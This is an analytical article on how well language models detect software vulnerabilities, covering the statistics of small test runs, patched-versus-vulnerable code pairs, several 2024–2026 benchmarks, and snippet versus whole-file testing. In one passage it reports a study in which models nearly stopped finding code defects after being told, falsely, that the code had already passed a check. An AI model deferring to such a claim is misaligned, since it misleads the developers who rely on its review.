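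Three runs are too few to rank the models, though. A model that is right 29% of the time will get three out of three in about 2.5% of attempts. By the usual 95% standard, a score of three out of three is compatible with a true rate anywhere from 29% to 100%, and a score of zero is compatible with any rate up to 71%. On the patched version, GPT-OSS-120b was right in all three runs and GPT-OSS-20b in none, but even that difference has a p-value of 0.10 in Fisher's exact test, a standard test for small samples. To show that a model is right at least 90% of the time, an evaluator would need about 36 correct runs in a row.

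All 39 runs also concern a single function. More runs would show how consistently the models judge this function, but not how they would judge others.

### What the small models found

The models' explanations support AISLE's case. Seven of the eight correctly calculated that 96 bytes remained in the buffer, and GPT-OSS-20b also worked out the maximum overflow of 304 bytes. A model that simply flagged `memcpy` as suspicious would not have arrived at those numbers. The small models did recognise the flaw, though in code that someone had already selected for them.

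But several of the models also reported an overflow when the check was in place. A maintainer who received only their reports would have to read the C code to find out which were true. To find the flaw in FreeBSD as a whole, a model must pass over many safe functions that also copy data into buffers, and the rerun gives reason to doubt that most of these models could do that unaided. The rerun doesn't show that Mythos Preview could do it, because AISLE didn't test Mythos Preview on the patched function.

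The LessWrong forum thread *Small models also found the vulnerabilities that Mythos found* repeated AISLE's original claim in its title. One commenter counted 12 false positives in 18 runs, not including Gemma's single run, and called this terrible specificity. The same commenter compared AISLE's task to telling a needle from a single straw, and the real task to finding a needle in a haystack.

Fort agrees that a model with this false positive rate would overwhelm maintainers with false reports, but replies that the system around the model has to catch them. Fort takes the result as support for the article's main thesis, that the value lies in the system rather than the model. This position is reasonable, but it changes what AISLE has to prove. If the system has to filter out false positives, testing models alone can't show that small models are good enough, because the filter might need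 a better model. Another commenter in the thread objected that AISLE had not demonstrated the filtering. The blog clearbluejar notes that AISLE later ran a complete scanner on both versions of the code.

To raise the pooled likelihood ratio on the FreeBSD twins to 18, the filter would have to discard 92% of the false alarms and keep every true one. The detector in the 50,000-function example had that ratio, and most of its alarms were still false.

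Fort also concedes that the prompt probably led the models to look for vulnerabilities. A neutral prompt might have produced fewer than 13 false alarms, but it might also have produced fewer than 20 correct detections. AISLE's results can't settle this because they don't include a comparison of prompts.

### A decoy without a twin

AISLE's article did include one test on safe code from the start. The code came from a benchmark by OWASP, a software security non-profit, and looks vulnerable to SQL injection, a flaw that lets an attacker's text become part of a database command. The program puts "safe", the user's input and "moresafe" in a list, removes the first item, and then uses the item at position 1 in a database query. Java counts positions from zero, so the program picks "moresafe" and the user's input never reaches the database.

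Fort tried more than 25 models on this snippet. GPT-OSS-20b, Kimi K2, DeepSeek R1 and OpenAI's o3 correctly classified the code as safe, while larger or newer models such as Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5.4 Mini did not. Fort describes the pattern as close to inverse scaling, meaning that smaller models do better. One snippet is weak evidence for such a pattern, especially since Fort says it was almost certainly in the models' training data. Fort first ran the test in May 2025, and Claude Opus 4.6 later passed it.

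A model that never flags anything would also pass this test. AISLE could have ruled this out by adding a vulnerable version of the snippet. Changing one character, so that the program takes the item at position 0, would put the user's input in the query.

The models also rank differently on the decoy and the patched FreeBSD function. GPT-OSS-20b passed the decoy but failed all three runs on the patched function, and GPT-OSS-120b did the reverse. A model's success on one deceptive piece of safe code is evidently a poor predictor of its success on another, so an evaluation needs many pairs.

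### How to run the control well

The prompt should be identical for both versions and should not suggest whether the code is vulnerable, because leading prompts can push a model toward either answer. *Mitigating LLM Sycophancy in Code Smell Detection Using Evidence-Guided Reasoning Prompts* (2026) examined code smells, which are signs of poor design and not necessarily vulnerabilities. When told falsely that the code had already passed an automated check, the two models tested almost stopped finding defects. For one type of smell, Llama 3.1's recall fell from 0.50 to nearly zero.

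Cichoń and Dmitruk asked their models whether a function was vulnerable and required them to give one of two fixed verdicts on the first line. The models then had to explain the flaw or why the function was safe. Requiring a verdict avoids the ambiguity Fort ran into with the decoy, when Claude Opus 4.5 traced the data correctly but still framed the code as a problem. Fort counts this answer as a failure in the main text and as a borderline pass in the appendix.

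Evaluators should also show the model each version in a separate conversation. A model that sees both at once can guess which is vulnerable from superficial differences such as length, since fixes usually add code. In Cichoń and Dmitruk's collection, the patched version was longer in 87.5% of pairs, so always calling the shorter version vulnerable would usually be right. Evaluators should remove comments too, because they can reveal the fix.

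Answers vary from run to run, so evaluators should repeat each test and publish all the verdicts. Cichoń and Dmitruk ran each version three times and used the majority verdict. A majority vote removes some random errors, but it can't correct a model that makes the same mistake every time, as three of AISLE's models did.

#### Scoring the flaw itself

Lu, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond True or False*, compared ten models' explanations with the known causes of 114 vulnerabilities and found that 30.3% of the correct verdicts rested on faulty reasoning. In one example, Claude Sonnet 4.5 correctly flagged a vulnerable function but identified the wrong line as the cause and described the instruction that caused the flaw as good practice. A developer who followed this advice would have left the vulnerability in place.

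A patch fixes one flaw but may leave others, so an alarm on patched code may be a false alarm about the old flaw or a correct report of a different one. Li, Yu and Wang (2026), in *From SFT to RL*, therefore use three grades for patched code. An answer is "correct" if it reports no vulnerability, "incorrect" if it reports the repaired flaw with exactly the same cause, and "unknown" if it reports only something else. They count "unknown" answers as acceptable. Lu and colleagues likewise excuse an alarm on patched code if the explanation leaves out the repaired flaw or recognises the fix.

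This rule can be too generous. In the FreeBSD case, the original cause was a missing check, but the models usually complained that the new check fails for negative numbers. Although that complaint is wrong, a judge could reasonably call it a different cause and grade the answer "unknown". Many of the 13 false alarms might then disappear from the score. Li and colleagues acknowledge that their rule gives an upper limit on precision. A careful evaluator would report the three grades separately and have an expert check at least a sample of the "unknown" answers.

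Evaluators often use another model to grade answers, and that model can also make mistakes. When Li and colleagues checked 400 gradings by hand, they found that GPT-4.1 mini had wrongly accepted 59 answers. Most of these named a plausible type of flaw but explained it incorrectly. GPT-OSS-120B made one mistake. The official description of a flaw can also be unclear. FreeBSD's advisory first describes an attack that requires no authentication and later describes one by an authenticated user. The grade should therefore depend on whether an answer identifies the cause of the flaw, not on whether it matches every detail of the official description.

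#### Checking the patch

If the fix is incomplete, the evaluator will penalize a model that correctly flags the patched version. The usual safeguard is to run the attack again on the patched code. *A Systematic Study of LLM-Based Architectures for Automated Patching* (2026) requires that patched code compile, keep its intended functions and no longer crash on the input that demonstrated the flaw. *Human Reviewers' Attitudes Toward LLM-generated Security Patches* (2026) uses a dataset with 106 vulnerabilities that come with such tests, which fail on the vulnerable version and pass on the patched one.

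A patched program can pass one test and still be vulnerable. Suppose a developer repairs `save_name` with a check that rejects names longer than 96 bytes, although the buffer holds only 64. The 100-byte name that used to crash the program no longer does, but an 80-byte name still overflows the buffer. Tests should include the longest name that fits and a name one byte longer, here 64 and 65 bytes.

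AISLE's results contain a possible dispute of this kind, over the size of the header. Anthropic's report on the flaw, *ANT-2026-MVVACQKN*, gives 32 bytes for the header and 96 for the credential, and markj's check is also based on eight fields of four bytes. DeepSeek R1 miscounted, calculating that the header takes up 40 bytes and leaves 88, which Fort calls arguably the most precise answer. If DeepSeek's figures were right, the official fix would still allow an eight-byte overflow and every alarm on the patched function would be justified, but the fix is sound on this point.

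#### Memorised patches

Cichoń and Dmitruk could not rule out that their models had memorised which version in each pair was vulnerable, because most of the pairs were public before any of the models were released. The FreeBSD fix dates from late March 2026, about two weeks before AISLE's test, so a model whose training ended before then cannot have memorised it. But such a model may well have been trained on the vulnerable version, which had been public for 17 years, and this could conceivably make it miss the new check.

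The best protection against memorised answers is to use flaws whose fixes appeared after the model's training ended. Evaluators can also create new pairs of flawed and safe code by planting a flaw in safe code, or disguise known pairs by renaming variables and rearranging the code without changing what it does. Lu and colleagues built 100 disguised examples to test whether models follow the code's logic or only recognise how it looks.

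#### A paired test

The statistics should treat each pair as a unit, because the two verdicts are not independent. Suppose a model judges 40 pairs. It gets both versions right in 12 pairs, flags both as vulnerable in 20, passes both in 4, and flags only the patched version in 4. Getting 30% of the pairs right looks slightly better than the 25% expected from random guessing.

Only the 16 pairs with two different verdicts can show whether the model responds to the fix. If it didn't, each of these pairs would be equally likely to be right or reversed. Sixteen coin tosses split at least as unevenly as 12 to 4 about 8% of the time, so the result is weak evidence, though the same proportions in 400 pairs would be overwhelming evidence.

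Cichoń and Dmitruk used a bootstrap instead. They repeatedly drew random samples from their pairs, always keeping twins together, to see how much the net score varied. For 37 of the 68 models, the 95% interval included zero. Repeated runs on one pair don't add pairs to either calculation, so by this standard each of AISLE's models has a sample size of one.

### Patched twins and ordinary code

Patched functions are unusually hard to recognize as safe because they still contain most of the code that surrounded a dangerous mistake. Most functions in a program don't copy network data into a small buffer, for example, so they look much less suspicious.

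A false positive rate measured on patched versions of vulnerable functions therefore can't stand in for the rate on ordinary code in Bayes' theorem. With AISLE's 68%, the calculation would predict about 34,000 false alarms in the 50,000-function program. The test doesn't support that prediction, because all 19 runs tested the same patched function.

Ding and colleagues' results show how far apart the two rates can be. They trained a small model, CodeT5, to detect vulnerable functions and tested it on their full test set and on pairs. The first row of this table is inferred from the accuracy and F1 they report for the full set, and the second row comes from the pair outcomes.

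| Safe examples | Sensitivity | False positive rate | Likelihood ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| All benign functions | 15% | 1.1% | 14 |
| Patched twins | 14.0% | 14.2% | 1.0 |

CodeT5 flagged the patched versions of vulnerable functions about 13 times as often as benign functions in general. In the full PrimeVul set, a flagged function was much more likely than average to be vulnerable, but within the pairs of vulnerable and patched versions, a flag did not indicate whether the flaw was present. The model had apparently learned what kinds of functions tend to have vulnerabilities but could not detect whether a particular function had one. Its flags can still help a team decide where to look first, though even the full set only approximates ordinary code.

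The rate for patched twins does apply to code that developers have just repaired. Suppose the team in the 50,000-function example fixes the 45 vulnerabilities its detector found and scans the program again. At the ordinary rate of 5%, the detector will flag about two of the 45 repaired functions. At the rate at which AISLE's models flagged the FreeBSD fix, it will flag about 31, and developers may conclude that their repairs failed.

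An evaluation therefore needs code from before and after the fix for many vulnerabilities, plus a large random sample of ordinary code. The before-and-after pairs show whether the AI responds to the flaw, and the random sample gives the false positive rate needed to predict how many alarms will be right. The sample has to be large because even if the AI raises no false alarms on 3,000 safe functions, the true rate could still be about 0.1%, or 50 false alarms in the example program. A random sample may also contain undiscovered vulnerabilities, about three in 3,000 functions at that program's base rate, so somebody has to examine every alarm before counting it as false.

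## What paired benchmarks have shown

At USENIX Security in 2024, Risse and Böhme presented VulnPatchPairs, a collection of vulnerable functions and their patched versions. According to *Trusting the Tool* (Liu and Gao, 2026), Risse and Böhme concluded that the best detectors of the time had learned features unrelated to the vulnerabilities and could not tell vulnerable functions from patched ones.

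Ding and colleagues checked 50 of the collection's supposedly vulnerable functions and confirmed a vulnerability in only 36%. Another 24% came from real security fixes but were not vulnerable by themselves. No detector can spot the repair in a pair that never contained a flaw, so the test probably made the detectors look worse than they were.

### PrimeVul and the collapse of older scores

Ding and colleagues built PrimeVul to get more accurate labels. In older datasets, every function that a security fix touched was usually labelled vulnerable, although programmers often change other code at the same time. In BigVul, a popular example, only 25% of the "vulnerable" labels were right. Also, 12.7% of the vulnerable functions in its test set were exact copies of functions in the training data. PrimeVul's two labelling rules were right for 86% and 92% of the functions in a sample.

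Scores fell sharply on the better data. When Ding and colleagues trained StarCoder2, a model with seven billion parameters, on BigVul, its F1 was 68.3% on BigVul but only 3.1% on PrimeVul. Much of the drop occurred because the model rarely flagged PrimeVul code as vulnerable, and it labeled both versions safe in 97.7% of pairs. Training on PrimeVul instead raised its F1 to 18.1%, but it still labeled both versions correctly in only 2.3% of pairs.

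GPT-4, then among the strongest models available, got 5.1% of pairs right when the prompt included two worked examples and 12.9% when it asked for step-by-step reasoning. Random guessing got 22.7%. This comparison became the paper's best-known result, but it slightly understates GPT-4's performance because it leaves out reversed pairs, in which only the patched version is flagged. Random guessing reversed 24.7% of pairs, while GPT-4 with step-by-step reasoning reversed 8.3%. Subtracting reversed pairs from correct ones gives a net score of 4.6 points for GPT-4 and about −2 for guessing, where zero means no response to the fix. GPT-4 responded only weakly, and it flagged both versions in 54% of pairs.

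### Agents, recent flaws and further training

An obvious objection to PrimeVul's test is that the models were given only a single function. *Benchmarking LLMs and LLM-based Agents in Practical Vulnerability Detection for Code Repositories* (Yildiz, Teo and colleagues, 2025) therefore compared plain prompting with agents, which work in several steps and can look up related functions. Its benchmark, JITVul, covers 879 CVEs of 91 types. The agents were better at telling vulnerable code from safe code, but both methods gave inconsistent results, sometimes misidentifying the flaw and sometimes over-analysing the checks that guard against it.

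Cichoń and Dmitruk collected the pair scores from JITVul. With a plain prompt, GPT-4o had an F1 of 66.0% but got 1.0% of pairs right. Flagging everything would give almost the same F1, so GPT-4o was evidently flagging nearly everything. Its best set-up got 19.1% of pairs right, slightly less than the smaller GPT-4o-mini's 20.2%.

*From Lab to Reality* (Lu and Lagaisse, 2025) tested two detectors trained for the task, ReVeal and LineVul, and four language models with downloadable weights on 200 CVEs in Linux and Chromium. To guard against memorised answers, it used CVEs that became public from May 2025 onwards, after the release of every language model in the test. Most of the detectors and models could neither detect the flaws reliably nor distinguish the 263 vulnerable functions from their patched versions. The dataset also includes the other functions from the same files, for a total of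 13,326 functions, of which 2% are vulnerable. It is therefore one of the few datasets to combine paired tests with a roughly realistic base rate, though files that needed a security fix are not a random sample of code.

Fine-tuning, which means training an existing model further on examples of the task, might be expected to help. Huang, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *The Semantic Trap*, fine-tuned five models from the Qwen, Llama and DeepSeek families. They did this twice, with the same vulnerable functions each time. One training set contrasted these functions with their patched versions and the other with unrelated safe code. Their opening example is a function in the database PostgreSQL that collects data piece by piece in a buffer:

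```c
while (len > 0) {
    res = pullf_read(pf, len, &tmp);
    /* ... */
    memcpy(tmpbuf + total, tmp, res);
    total += res;
    len -= res;      /* the fix adds this line */
}
```

The variable `len` holds the space left in the buffer. Without the last line, `len` never decreases inside the loop, so later reads can run past the buffer's end. A fine-tuned Qwen3-8B classified the code as vulnerable both with and without that line.

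Across the experiments, fine-tuning improved the usual scores, but the models still struggled to distinguish vulnerable functions from patched ones. They did better when the patch changed more of the code. Harmless edits, such as renaming a function, could sharply reduce their accuracy, though such edits should not affect a model that follows the code's logic.

Broader comparisons of models rarely go into this detail. *TREAT* (Gao, Li and colleagues, 2025) tested 26 models on PrimeVul functions as one of several coding tasks. Claude Sonnet 4 led with 69.5%, followed by GPT-5 with 67.3%, and the rest scored between 46% and 62%. The overview table gives one percentage per model without naming the measure. On a balanced test, 67.3% would be a modest result if it were accuracy, but barely better than flagging every function as vulnerable if it were F1.

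### A record recall that carried no information

*MultiVer* (Rajan, 2026) presented a system of four agents, some using Claude Opus 4.5, that examined code for security, correctness, performance and style. The system flagged code if either the security or the correctness agent reported a problem. On PyVul, a dataset of real flaws in Python packages, its recall was 82.7%, which Rajan described as state of the art for a system without fine-tuning.

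The test had 100 vulnerable samples and 102 fixed ones. MultiVer flagged 85.0% of the fixed samples, a very slightly higher rate than for the vulnerable ones. The table compares MultiVer with two systems whose scores Rajan took from earlier work, and with a program that flags all 202 samples. The last column is based on the assumption that about half the samples were vulnerable in each case.

| System | Recall | Precision | F1 | Likelihood ratio |
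|---|---|---|---|---|
| MultiVer | 82.7% | 48.8% | 61.4% | 0.97 |
| Flag everything | 100% | 49.5% | 66.2% | 1.0 |
| GPT-3.5, fine-tuned | 81.3% | 63.9% | 71.6% | 1.8 |
| GPT-4, not fine-tuned | 33.3% | 65.8% | 44.3% | 1.9 |

Flagging every sample as vulnerable beats MultiVer on recall, precision and F1. GPT-4 has the lowest recall and F1 in the table, but its alarms are the most informative about whether code is vulnerable.

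Rajan's other experiments show the same pattern. Removing a component that retrieves similar examples raised recall to 92.0% and the false positive rate to 94.1%, while a stricter voting rule lowered them to 37.7% and 35.3%. Both changes affected how often the system raised an alarm, but hardly affected how well an alarm indicated that code was vulnerable.

Rajan defended the trade-off by arguing that a missed vulnerability may lead to a breach, while a false alarm only takes time to review. That argument holds only if the alarms are better than chance. MultiVer flagged about 84% of the samples, and a reviewer who picked 84% of the samples at random would find about 84% of the vulnerabilities.

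Rajan's paper reported the 85% openly and called it the main obstacle to using the system, although the abstract mentioned only recall, precision and F1. The paper still concluded that the system was acceptable for audits before release, but not for blocking code automatically.

MultiVer's test contained fixed code, but Lira, Fonseca and colleagues (2026), in *Vulnerability Detection with Interprocedural Context in Multiple Languages*, tested four models on vulnerable functions only. With no safe functions there can be no false positives, so precision "equals 1.0 under all conditions by construction", as they state. They report an F1 of at least 0.978 for Gemini 3 Flash on C code, but a program that flagged every function would score 1.

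The missing safe code also weakens the main finding, that showing a model related functions often makes it perform worse. GPT-4.1 Mini's recall fell from 74% to 54% when it was also shown the functions that the target function calls. The extra code may have made the model worse at telling vulnerable code from safe code. Or it may have made the model less likely to flag any code, which would also have reduced false alarms and could be an improvement.

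The study has better evidence than its F1 scores. Lira and colleagues read a sample of the explanations and found that Claude Haiku 4.5 had correctly identified and explained the vulnerability in 93.6% of cases, which it could not have done by flagging code indiscriminately. But AISLE's small models also explained the FreeBSD overflow well, and most of them then flagged the patched version too.

### Results for the models of 2026

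Most of the models above are old by late 2026 standards. In September, Cichoń and Dmitruk tested seven newer ones on 200 PrimeVul pairs, again showing them only the function. Grok 4.3 got 18% of the pairs right, Claude Opus 4.8 got 9% and GPT-5.2 got 8%, so two of these three did worse than GPT-4 had in 2024. The samples differ, and 200 pairs are too few for small gaps to mean much, but the results showed no sign of the progress that the same companies' models had made elsewhere.

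On Cichoń and Dmitruk's own larger set, GPT-5.2 flagged both the vulnerable and patched versions in 82% of pairs and had the highest F1 of the seven models. Across all combinations of model and benchmark, F1 correlated strongly with the share of pairs in which a model flagged both versions (rank correlation 0.86), but barely with the share of pairs it got right (0.16).

Two months later Pinzger, Stengg and colleagues (2026) published much higher scores in *SBVUL*. Their system uses two agents that can search the program's whole repository. One looks for statements that an attacker could exploit, and the other investigates each candidate and marks it confirmed, ruled out or uncertain. The system labels a function vulnerable if the second agent confirms at least one candidate. They ran it on 200 PrimeVul pairs from 104 projects. The net scores below come from their rounded rates.

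| Model | Vulnerable versions flagged | Patched versions flagged | Pairs right | Net score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 94% | 54% | 42.0% | 40 |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 84% | 61% | 29.5% | 23 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 59% | 37% | 26.0% | 22 |
| Qwen 3.8 (27B) | 42% | 23% | 23.5% | 19 |

Opus 5.5 clearly responds to the fixes. Its net score was 40, while Opus 4.8 scored at most 9 in the September test. The two tests also used different tools and samples of pairs, so it's unclear how much of the gain is due to the newer model. The surrounding system can evidently matter a lot. Pinzger and colleagues cite VulTriage, which got 33.8% of PrimeVul's pairs right with the much older GPT-4o by adding descriptions of the code's structure and of common weaknesses. Memory of the flaws may also have helped, since about two thirds of those in the SBVUL sample became public in 2021 or 2022.

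Even so, Opus 5.5 flagged more than half of the patched functions. If a reviewer has one version of a pair and thinks it is equally likely to be the vulnerable or the patched one, a flag from the model raises the probability that it is the vulnerable version from 50% to about 64%. The absence of a flag is more useful, since it lowers that probability to about 12%.

Many of those alarms on patched code may have been about something other than the repaired flaw. Pinzger and colleagues have a more lenient rule that counts an alarm on a patched function as wrong only if an explanation points to the vulnerability that the patch fixed. For vulnerable functions, the rule requires a correct explanation but not the exact line. Opus 5.5 gets 75.5% of pairs right under this rule, so in at least a third of all pairs it must have flagged the patched function for some other reason. If those other flaws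 are real, the stricter score of 42% understates the model's ability, but if they aren't, a maintainer would still have to read the reports.

Phoenix, a system that uses small models, scored 64.4% on PrimeVul's pairs without relying on a lenient scoring rule. However, it first writes a specification of how the code should behave, using both versions of the code in the test pair, the CVE description and the message that accompanied the fix. Pinzger and colleagues point out that the input therefore includes the correct answer. Someone searching for an unknown flaw would have only the unpatched code.

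When scores depend on explanations, they also depend on who grades them. *Can Agentic Code Review Catch Vulnerabilities Before They Are Merged?* (2026) tests agents, some running on GPT-6 models, on buggy tasks and their fixed companions. Opus 5.5 and Sonnet 4.6 graded identical reports and disagreed on 67 of the buggy tasks but only one of the fixed companions. The disagreements nearly cancelled out overall, but not for individual models. GPT-6 Sol, for example, was credited with a net eight more detections when Opus graded than when Sonnet did.

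### Why models fail on pairs

Wrong labels can account for some failures, especially in older data. Huang and colleagues combined PrimeVul with two datasets in which, according to Ding and colleagues, only 52% and 60% of the "vulnerable" labels were correct. Some of the apparent model errors in Huang's study were therefore probably labeling errors. This explanation is much weaker for PrimeVul alone. When Pinzger and colleagues checked their pairs by hand, they replaced only four for lacking an exploitable statement in the supposedly vulnerable function, far too few to explain why Opus 5.5 flagged 54% of the patched functions.

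Ding and colleagues suggested that models lack context. Whether a function is safe may depend on checks elsewhere in the program, in which case even a human expert could not judge it from its own code. JITVul's results partly support this, since its agents did better than plain prompting, although they also had more steps to reason. But context is evidently not enough. In the SBVUL test, DeepSeek searched and read files about 59 times per function and still flagged 61% of the patched versions as vulnerable. Opus 5.5 searched and read files about 16 times per function and got many more pairs right.

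The wording of the prompt may also make models more likely to report vulnerabilities. Lira and colleagues first asked whether the function contained a vulnerability. Most of their instructions for the explanation were about describing one, and only the last covered safe code. Yet models given the same kind of prompt can err in opposite directions. With two worked examples in the prompt, GPT-3.5 labeled both versions safe in 78% of PrimeVul's pairs, while GPT-4 labeled both vulnerable in 72%.

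A model's readiness to raise an alarm also seems to be largely separate from its ability to notice a fix. Cichoń and Dmitruk tested eight models in versions modified to stop them refusing requests. The modification often changed how readily a model raised alarms. Qwen3-4B, for instance, went from flagging both the vulnerable and the patched code in 26% of pairs to 7%. But in seven of the eight cases the net score moved by no more than 3.5 points. If prompts work similarly, a more neutral one would mostly trade false alarms for missed vulnerabilities. Cichoń and Dmitruk used only one prompt, so they could not test this.

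Liu and Gao tested suggestion more directly, using 916 PrimeVul pairs and eleven model configurations. They added notes to the code, some true and some false, that looked like output from an analysis tool. False notes that a missing check was present lowered the detection of real vulnerabilities by up to 19 percentage points. False notes that a patched function lacked its new check never significantly lowered accuracy, and often raised it, because the model looked for the check and found it. A specific false alarm can therefore do less harm than a false reassurance, presumably because it directs the model to something it can verify.

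Their preliminary study also suggests that the models read the code correctly. DeepSeek's chat model got 10 of 30 pairs right, but almost all its statements about what individual lines did were correct. Its mistakes came from overlooking details and misjudging the importance of those it noticed. Giving the model correct facts from a program analysis raised its score only to 11 pairs.

The best-supported explanation is that models react to what both versions have in common. Rajan gives the example of two functions that differ by a single validation call. MultiVer flags both because both handle web addresses. Cichoń and Dmitruk found this tendency in 64 of the 68 models they tested, which gave the two versions the same verdict more often than they would have if they had judged each independently.

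*Look Here, Then Decide* (2026) reports the effect for a small model that gives each function a score. A randomly chosen vulnerable function outscored a randomly chosen safe one 73% of the time, but it outscored a randomly chosen patched one only 56% of the time. Vulnerable functions outscored their own patched versions in only 30 of 71 pairs, with 16 ties. For one flaw in cJSON, a library for reading JSON data, the vulnerable version scored 0.307 and the patched one 0.294.

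Models may still contain the information needed to tell the versions apart. Cichoń and Dmitruk trained a linear probe, a simple classifier, on models' internal activity while they processed the code. Among pairs of nearly equal length, it typically ranked the vulnerable version above the patched one 78% of the time. For the six models whose written verdicts they scored the same way, the verdicts ranked the versions correctly only 50% to 57% of the time across all pairs. However, the probe's success rate fell to about 55% where the fix had removed code instead of adding it, so it may have learned what patches usually look like rather than whether a flaw is gone.

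If models attend to the wrong part of the code, training them on pairs should shift their attention to the code that differs, but the results so far are mixed. Huang and colleagues' models still often failed on pairs after such training. Ding and colleagues tried contrastive learning, which trains a model to represent vulnerable and safe functions differently, but it raised the share of pairs that one small model got right only from 1.6% to 2.3%.

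*PatchCon* (Lu, Rostami Mazrae and Lagaisse, 2026) used the same general method but gave extra weight to the contrast between a function and its own patched twin. On pairs from the Linux kernel, its small model got 32.6% right, about the same as a much more expensive method based on GPT-4o. The best competing model reproduced in the paper got 20.6%. The small model also led the reproduced models on vulnerabilities absent from its training data. Judging how much of its performance is a real response to the fix requires knowing how many pairs it reversed.

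## From selected snippets to whole codebases

In the paired tests, an evaluator picked the function and the model only had to judge it. Someone searching for an unknown flaw must first decide where to look. Preselecting the function makes the task easier, but it can also leave out code that the model needs for a sound verdict.

### What the choice of a snippet gives away

In the 50,000-function program, a function drawn at random has a 0.1% chance of being vulnerable. If an evaluator shows a model only one of the 50 vulnerable functions, the base rate is 100% and every alarm is correct, however poor the detector. Adding the patched version of that function lowers the base rate to 50%, which is still 500 times the rate in the program.

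Evaluators often supply hints too, and *BountyBench* (Zhang, Ji and colleagues, 2025) measured how much the hints help. Eight AI agents searched full codebases for 40 flaws that organisations had paid bounties for. An agent normally got credit for a detection only if it wrote an attack that worked on the vulnerable version and failed on a patched one. Without a hint, the agents' detections were worth $9,700 in total. When the agents knew the class of weakness, such as an authorisation check that a user can bypass, the total rose to $18,705.

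Bounties ranged from $10 to $30,485, so the totals are a poor measure of the number of flaws. Success rates rose when agents had more information. No agent detected more than 12.5% of the flaws without a hint. The same agents exploited between 32.5% and 67.5% of them when they had the whole bug report and a test that their attack had to pass.

Zhang and colleagues note that fewer than 1,000 weakness classes exist, so a tool could supply this hint itself by trying every class in turn. That would find more flaws, but each extra class tried is another chance of a false alarm. In *Vulnerability Localization Benchmark*, Priyanshu, Vijay and colleagues (2026) gave agents a whole codebase and the name of one weakness class, once before a fix and once after it. GPT-5.5, the best model at locating the flaws, still reported vulnerable files in 72% of the patched codebases. At that rate, checking a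 single codebase for each of the benchmark's 147 classes would produce wrong reports for about 106 of them. The real number would probably be lower, because code that has just been patched for a class of flaw looks more suspicious than code that never had one.

### Checks outside the function

Whether `save_name` is vulnerable depends on code that a snippet leaves out. Suppose that only one function in the program calls it:

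```c
void handle_request(const char *input, size_t length) {
    if (length <= 64)
        save_name(input, length);
}
```

No sender can trigger the overflow now, because names longer than 64 bytes never reach `save_name`. If a programmer later adds a second caller without the length check, the overflow becomes possible even though `save_name` hasn't changed. A model given only `save_name` therefore cannot determine whether the overflow can happen.

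In *Top Score on the Wrong Exam*, Risse, Liu and Böhme (2024) examined how often confirming a vulnerability in a function requires information from outside it. Two researchers spent more than 150 hours reviewing 300 functions that three popular datasets label as vulnerable. They confirmed a vulnerability in 151, and needed outside information every time. Usually they had to know what values the callers could pass in, or what another function did. For example, one function divides by `num_splits` and crashes if it is zero, but its callers might already rule out zero.

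Risse and colleagues then took 90 functions labelled secure and tried to think of a reasonable program in which each would be vulnerable. They succeeded for 82. They conclude that it makes no sense to ask whether an isolated function is vulnerable, although 88% of the 81 papers they surveyed had defined the task that way. Yildiz and colleagues likewise note that real vulnerabilities often arise through a chain of function calls.

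The argument is convincing about certainty, but a function can still carry evidence on its own. A copy without a length check deserves suspicion even if a caller might supply the check. The test on secure functions was also easy to pass, because many C functions misbehave if a caller gives them an invalid pointer. Still, the study establishes that even a perfect detector could not reliably get full marks on such a dataset. A model's errors there may come from poor judgement or missing information, and the score doesn't separate the two.

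Something else must then explain the high scores in earlier research. Risse and colleagues trained a simple classifier only on how often each word appeared in a function. It couldn't tell whether a check came before or after a copy, yet it reached an F1 of 86% on BigVul, where the best published system had 96%, and 62% on Devign, where the best had 68%. The exact duplicates that Ding and colleagues found in BigVul may have helped it there. On DiverseVul, the classifier scored only 11%, compared with 48% for the best system, so word counts don't explain every published result.

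A snippet test can therefore overstate a model's ability, because someone has already found the relevant code, or understate it, because the snippet leaves out the check that determines whether the code is vulnerable. Testing the same flaw with different amounts of surrounding code shows which effect is larger.

### One function or the whole file

Semgrep's *Needles and haystacks* (2026) made this comparison with two flaws from Anthropic's announcement of Mythos Preview, the FreeBSD overflow and a flaw in OpenBSD's networking code. Semgrep ran each of five models eight times on the whole file and eight times on the vulnerable function alone. The prompt was roughly "find the vulnerability in this file", which implied that there was one.

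Semgrep used six grades for the FreeBSD flaw. The top three, which the table combines under "main finding", required an answer to identify the right function as its main finding. The first grade also required the size of the overflow or the limit that determines it, and the second required an explanation of how rounding up the credential's length contributes to the flaw. The third had no further requirement. An answer got the fourth grade if it mentioned the function as a secondary finding or after correcting a wrong first answer. The fifth grade was for misses, and the sixth was for empty or refused answers.

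| Model | Whole file, main finding | Whole file, secondary finding | Function alone, main finding |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0 of 8 | 7 of 8 | 8 of 8 |
| GPT-5.4 | 2 of 8 | 0 of 8 | 8 of 8 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0 of 8 | 0 of 8 | 8 of 8 |
| Qwen 3.6 Plus | 0 of 8 | 1 of 8 | 7 of 8 |
| DeepSeek R1 | 0 of 8 | 0 of 8 | 0 to 4 of 8 |

DeepSeek's result is a range because Semgrep's text mentions only misses and empty answers, but its run-by-run results include four correct answers.

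The three frontier models were right in all 24 runs on the function alone, but in only 2 of 24 on the whole file. The drop was similar for OpenBSD. Four of the five models described at least part of the flaw in every run on the function alone, but only one of the 40 whole-file runs had the right function as its main finding. The fifth model, Gemini, missed the flaw in all eight of its runs on the function alone. One DeepSeek run described the flaw correctly but concluded that the code was safe.

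The models' ranking depends on the grading rule. On the FreeBSD file, GPT-5.4 beat Opus 4.6 by two runs to none when only the main finding counted, but Opus won by seven to two when any mention counted. A maintainer who reads every finding would prefer Opus, and one who reads only the first would prefer GPT-5.4. Semgrep also graded a main finding other than the target bug as a miss, without saying whether it was a real flaw.

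None of the 80 FreeBSD runs received the top grade. In AISLE's test, the much smaller GPT-OSS-20b worked out the size of the overflow, but its prompt revealed more.

Semgrep writes that finding a known flaw means little without knowing how many false positives came with it. Its own experiment didn't measure false positives on patched code, because it didn't include a patched version of the function. The 24 correct answers on the vulnerable function therefore don't show that the models could tell it from the patched version. AISLE's models were also right every time on the vulnerable function, but they usually flagged the patched version too.

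Eight runs are also too few to rule out an occasional success. A model that finds a flaw once in 100 attempts will miss it in all eight 92% of the time. These older models were unreliable in the experiment, where they were given a file and a simple prompt, but they might succeed in a pipeline like Anthropic's, with about a thousand runs and the means to test each suspicion.

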